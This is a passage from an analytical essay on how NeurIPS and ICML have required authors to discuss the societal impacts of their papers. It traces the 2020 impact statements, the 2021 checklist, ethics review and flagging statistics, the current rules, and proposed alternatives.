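Prunkl and colleagues had also hoped for more modest benefits. Statements might make authors reflect, and might show which risks the field agreed on, so that policymakers and other experts could see where to help. Ashurst and colleagues found some evidence for both. Most authors had at least attempted the task, and their statements often discussed privacy and bias but rarely labor, which gives a rough idea of what the field was overlooking.

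### Why so many statements were thin

Ashurst and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. NeurIPS made the section mandatory but set no standard of quality, and authors faced no penalty for a poor statement alone. Prunkl and colleagues had made a similar point about time. An author near a deadline can improve either the experiments or the impact statement, and only the experiments are likely to get the paper accepted. NeurIPS had left the section out of the page limit, but writing it still took time.

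The survey fits this explanation well, since people who think nobody will consider a statement have little reason to spend much time on it. But better incentives may not be enough. Impact statements help determine who gets National Science Foundation grants, and Prunkl and colleagues cite scientists who complained that those statements were poor too.

Confusion about the purpose is easier to demonstrate because it is visible in the texts. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors discussed only benefits to society, while others discussed only effects on their own technical field. Some considered only new impacts, or only those that might occur within about six months. A few wrote about reproducibility, which is a different subject. Authors used to grant applications, where "broader impacts" usually means benefits, may have assumed that NeurIPS wanted the same. That would explain some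 of the positive tilt without any intent to hide anything.

The complaint that authors had too little guidance is only partly convincing. The official instructions were brief, and 92% of survey respondents said examples would have helped. But someone who finished the statement in under an hour cannot have made much use of Hecht's post or the Centre for the Governance of AI's guide. Guidance probably mattered most to authors who were willing to try and whose work was a hard case, such as a general-purpose algorithm with no obvious users. Prunkl and colleagues point out that predicting the uses of such work is difficult even for social scientists who specialize in it.

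Ashurst and colleagues also argued that one year was too short a trial. Authors had little warning and few models to follow, and a field needs time to develop good practice. This is a fair reason not to reject the requirement on the 2020 results alone. The argument would be more persuasive if the main problem had been inexperience, which tends to fade with time. Authors who believed that reviewers ignored their statements would have had no more reason to work on them in a second year, and could have borrowed from the 1,898 statements already written.

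## How the statement became a checklist

NeurIPS required a separate broader impact section for only one year. In March 2021, the new program chairs replaced it with a paper checklist, a set of questions about responsible research that authors answer at the end of their submission. One question was about harm to society, and authors could answer that they had not discussed it.

### Why the chairs dropped the section

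In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) described how they reached the decision. They read authors' responses to a NeurIPS survey, listened to the workshop at which Hecht spoke, looked at similar efforts in other communities and talked to researchers who had thought hard about the subject. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it.

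The chairs gave no figures from the survey. The wish for guidance is plausible, since many authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey were unsure how reviewers would assess the statements. The wish for flexibility is more ambiguous. It could come from authors who wanted, for example, to discuss privacy risks next to the experiment that creates them, or from authors who would rather write nothing, and the checklist satisfied both.

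The 2021 chairs built on a checklist that NeurIPS had introduced in 2019 for reproducibility, meaning whether other researchers could repeat the work and get the same results. They added questions about limitations, research ethics and societal impact, and put the questions in the template file authors use to write their papers, hoping authors would think about them early. This partly follows Hecht's advice, but most researchers probably open the template long after they have chosen the project.

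The chairs listed the ACM's guidance on reporting negative impacts as one of their inspirations. They may have meant the FCA proposal, though they did not name it and it had never been ACM policy.

### What changed in 2021

The new rules differed from those of 2020 in four main ways:

- Authors answered yes, no or n/a to the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?", which Ashurst and colleagues quote. The chairs promised that a "no" would not be grounds for rejection.
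- Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.
- Authors and reviewers received ethics guidelines. In these, NeurIPS (2021) asked authors to comment, for example, on whether their data contained personal information or could worsen bias against people of a particular gender, race or sexuality.
- Authors could answer the ethics reviewers' comments. Ethics reviewers could not reject a paper, but the program chairs could do so in extreme cases.

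In 2021, unlike in 2020, discussing harm took space from the experiments, which gave authors a new reason to keep it brief. The chairs encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impacts, but they could use it for more results instead.

NeurIPS could already reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. Its call that year reserved the right to do so whatever the paper's scientific quality, and the chairs reported rejecting four papers that way. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, wrongly write that NeurIPS did not have this power until 2021. They may have been thinking of the narrower rule that reviewers could not reject a paper solely for its impact statement. If anything, ethics reviewers had more power in 2020, when the communications chair told VentureBeat that NeurIPS would accept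 a flagged paper only if they assessed it positively.

### What authors wrote when they had a choice

Liu and colleagues wrote a program that searched every paper accepted in 2021 for five phrases, such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and copied the text from the phrase up to the next section heading. It found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. About four-fifths of these papers had one in the main text, and the rest only in an appendix. The median discussion in the main text was 113 words long, somewhat shorter than the median statement of 2020.

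The 32.9% can't be compared directly with the 90% of papers whose authors attempted a statement in 2020, so the gap doesn't show that most authors gave up. In 2020 the section was mandatory, so Ashurst and colleagues only had to decide which statements were opt-outs. In 2021 the discussion was voluntary and could be anywhere, so Liu and colleagues had to search for it. Their program would miss a discussion of deepfakes that used none of the five phrases. It would also count a statement saying only that a theoretical paper has no societal impact, which Ashurst and colleagues would probably have called an opt-out.

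To check for discussions the program had missed, Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the 1,566 papers in which it had found nothing, and none of them discussed societal impact. With so small a sample, though, the program could still have missed a discussion in up to about 22% of such papers, at the usual 95% confidence level, which would raise the share with a discussion to roughly 48%. So the share almost certainly fell when NeurIPS stopped requiring a section, but these two studies don't establish by how much. They also don't show that authors thought less about impact, since an author could consider the question carefully and then answer "n/a".

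Liu and colleagues then read a random 30% of the discussions, or 231. NeurIPS had asked only about negative impacts, but 84 of the discussions (36%) covered positive ones, and some covered nothing else. Twenty-six (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in five (2.2%) the authors had implemented one. One of those five teams worked on transformers, a type of model that takes a lot of computing power to train, and had developed an approximation that needed less, which would reduce the environmental harm. Another team warned that its algorithm could help someone identify minorities and discriminate against them. It wrote that this must not happen, but didn't say who should prevent it.

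Many authors placed the harm outside their control. In 33 statements (14%) they blamed malicious users, and in 41 (18%) they wrote about people applying the method in the wrong setting. Others left the problem to practitioners, future research or their subfield. One team wrote that clustering methods in general have problems with fairness and privacy and that its paper was not expected to add new ones. That may well be true, but every team working on clustering could write the same sentence, and then nobody would have to deal with the problem.

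Liu and colleagues worry that the exercise could backfire, because authors who keep writing that the consequences are beyond their control may come to believe it more firmly. This is plausible, but they studied texts rather than beliefs. Testing it would require surveying the same authors repeatedly over several years.

### What ethics reviewers asked for

Liu and colleagues also read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private, so the sample heavily overrepresents accepted papers.

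Ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 64 reviews (66.7%) and removing something in only six. In 49 reviews (51%) they asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 (27.1%) to take steps to reduce it. Twenty-one reviews (21.9%) raised policy matters, such as missing details of approval from an institutional review board, which oversees research on human subjects. Sixty-seven (69.8%) raised broader issues such as bias, surveillance and dubious datasets.

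One ethics reviewer complained that a team had largely ignored negative impacts even though the call for papers had asked about them. The team disputed this but promised to discuss surveillance and social robotics. In practice, ethics reviewers spent much of their time judging the quality of the disclosure, which Hecht had told ordinary reviewers to do in 2020.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews and were generally open to at least some of the advice. One team agreed to replace a withdrawn dataset of 80 million small images, explaining that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had. But NeurIPS verified such promises before final acceptance only for papers it had accepted conditionally.

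Such cases were rare. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, called the reviews "educational, not prohibitive". The chairs conditionally accepted eight papers for ethical reasons, and all eight got in. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions.

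### Which papers they saw

Ethics reviewers can help only with papers that someone flags, and ordinary reviewers flagged them inconsistently. In 2021 they flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and for 97% of those papers only one reviewer raised the flag. That year NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees as an experiment. Bengio and colleagues report that reviewers flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates, but only three papers were on both lists. When one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time. An author who leaves out a danger therefore has a good chance that no one will flag the paper.

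The experts also disagreed. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a quarter of the papers with two ethics reviews, only one reviewer saw an ethical issue, and in about a third, neither did. The checklist helped less than the chairs had hoped, because authors' pointers to the relevant sections were not enough and ethics reviewers often had to read the whole paper.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) described similar trouble a year later. Of the 419 papers that reviewers flagged in the main track, 103 had no apparent ethical issue, and reviewers had flagged more than 112 without explanation. People were still asking whether an ethical problem alone could get a technically sound paper rejected, although NeurIPS had answered that in its 2020 call. In the separate track for datasets and benchmarks, 50 of the 81 flagged papers had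 no apparent issue. The other 31 had confirmed issues, which in four papers were severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

In 2023, the conference published a Code of Ethics and made main-track reviewers name an area of concern whenever they flagged a paper. NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of flagged submissions fell from 4.37% to 3.77%, and its ethics chairs believed that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be right for datasets and benchmarks, where the rate fell from 25% to 11%. In the main track it fell only from 3.48% to 3.20%, possibly because reviewers raised fewer careless flags once they had to give a reason.

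### The current rules

NeurIPS has kept the checklist but changed its question on societal impact. In 2023, as Hullman quotes it, the question began "If appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper", which let authors decide whether it applied to them. NeurIPS gave reviewers firmer instructions in its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), under which every submission should discuss negative impacts and ways to mitigate any it identified. NeurIPS (2025) told authors that they did not need a "broader impacts" section but should still consider negative impacts, and that any discussion had to fit within the page limit.

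In its checklist template, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". The 2021 chairs had left out the positive impacts. Authors must justify every answer in a sentence or two, even "n/a". NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review and publishes the checklist with each accepted paper. In April 2026, the guide on NeurIPS's website still had the older question, which covered only negative impacts, and made justifications optional. Authors should follow the template, since that is what they submit.

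Under the guidelines in the template, authors should consider harms from misuse, from wrong results, and from the technology working exactly as intended. For the home-care robot team, the last category would include job losses. The guidelines are more lenient about general methods, so a team with a generic algorithm for training neural networks does not need to mention that it could speed up the making of deepfakes. Hecht and colleagues would presumably have objected to this, since they wanted even researchers working on data storage to discuss privacy.

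Answering "no" is still generally not grounds for rejection, but it can hurt a paper's chances of acceptance. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS gives reviewers the example of a paper that fails to discuss its dual-use implications, meaning how people could use a beneficial method to cause harm. Reviewers may treat this as a clear ethical concern without consulting an expert, and must decide whether to ask for a revision or favor rejection. They are also supposed to reserve the two highest scores for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations". The general promise about answering "no" may therefore not protect an author whose method has an obvious misuse.

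ICML required a separate statement. Under the rule that Hullman quoted in 2024, it goes at the end of the paper, doesn't count toward the page limit, and covers ethical aspects and future societal consequences. Authors with little to add may write that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hullman found this slightly amusing, since it lets authors claim to be important without going into detail. ICML still relied on the statement in its 2025 guidance on ethics flags, where it told authors who use datasets with copyrighted material to address the issue there. Because the opt-out sentence has standard wording, researchers could count many of the opt-outs with a text search.

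### Hullman's alternative

In 2024, Hullman suggested that authors discuss impacts in the related work section and cite critics of the technology. This would deal with some of these problems. Authors don't know how reviewers use impact statements, but they have a good idea of what happens when they leave out an important earlier paper. They would also start from what experts on society have written, and add their own thoughts only where those experts had missed something.

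Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that impact statements rest on a different premise, which is that authors are uniquely placed to comment on the harms of their work before anyone deploys it. Hullman replied that it seems contradictory to believe both that seeing harms takes careful reflection and that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

This reply is too quick, because someone who built a system can easily see harms that nobody else would, such as the chance that a home-care robot drops a client. A commenter also objected that new research may have no critical literature to cite. They predicted a rush to write the standard critical paper on each popular method, which authors would keep citing even after better ones appeared.

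The suggestion works best for harms common to a whole subfield. The clustering team could cite whoever found the problems with fairness, and a reader could then check whether the new method makes them worse. NeurIPS authors can already do this because they choose where to put the discussion, but ICML would have to change its rule. At either conference, authors should still have room for a few sentences about harms that nobody has studied yet.

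The commenter's best idea was to excuse a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and compare the two groups a year later. A year is probably too short to see effects on society, but the comparison might show whether the requirement changes what authors put in their papers or work on next. NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its review process, so the idea is plausible.

### Choosing a mechanism

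A conference that wants authors to consider harm can use any of these mechanisms or combine them.

| | Separate statement | Checklist question | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What authors do | Write a passage on impact, or at least an opt-out | Answer yes, no or n/a and, under the 2026 NeurIPS rules, justify the answer | Respond to expert comments and perhaps revise |
| Who has to do it | Everyone | Everyone | Authors of flagged papers, about 3–4% at NeurIPS |
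| How it fails | Authors write something vague near the deadline | Authors tick a box and write little else | Reviewers flag the wrong papers or miss the right ones |
| What it keeps of the FCA proposal | A visible section on harms as well as benefits | A prompt to consider harms and remedies, with leniency toward honest authors | Reviewers who can press for a fuller account |

Authors write the most when the statement is separate. That format suits a conference on theory less well than one on applications, a field in which only 2% of authors opted out in 2020. The checklist takes theorists almost no effort, but a bare "yes" is not informative. NeurIPS now requires a justification, which is in effect a one-sentence impact statement, and authors could easily settle on a stock sentence for that too.

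Ethics review gives authors an answer from someone who knows the subject, but it needs many reviewers. NeurIPS recruited 105 in 2021 and 396 in 2023. Jean-Charles (2024), in *Supporting the Research Community and the Peer Review Process*, favors a dedicated committee over leaving ethics to ordinary reviewers or area chairs, but warns that it could delay decisions on some papers. Organizers can rely less on flags by searching submissions for withdrawn datasets and for terms such as "facial recognition", as NeurIPS did in 2021 and 2022.

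Because NeurIPS papers vary widely, it would be sensible to ask all authors for a justified answer and require a paragraph with citations only when their work has a foreseeable application. Ethics reviewers could then concentrate on papers that a search or a reviewer identifies. Requiring citations would introduce a part of the FCA proposal that NeurIPS has never adopted, the requirement for evidence behind each claimed impact. The dual-use example in the 2026 handbook already comes close to another part, that reviewers might reject a paper for not fully describing its harms.

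*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) calls the NeurIPS and FCA requirements worthwhile but objects that they apply only at the end of a project. It proposes a board that reviews projects at the beginning, before researchers have settled on their data and models. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus, have launched ethics reviews that help decide which projects get approval. Such reviews are closer to what Hecht and his co-authors wanted from reviewers of grant proposals, who can ask for changes before anyone has built anything.
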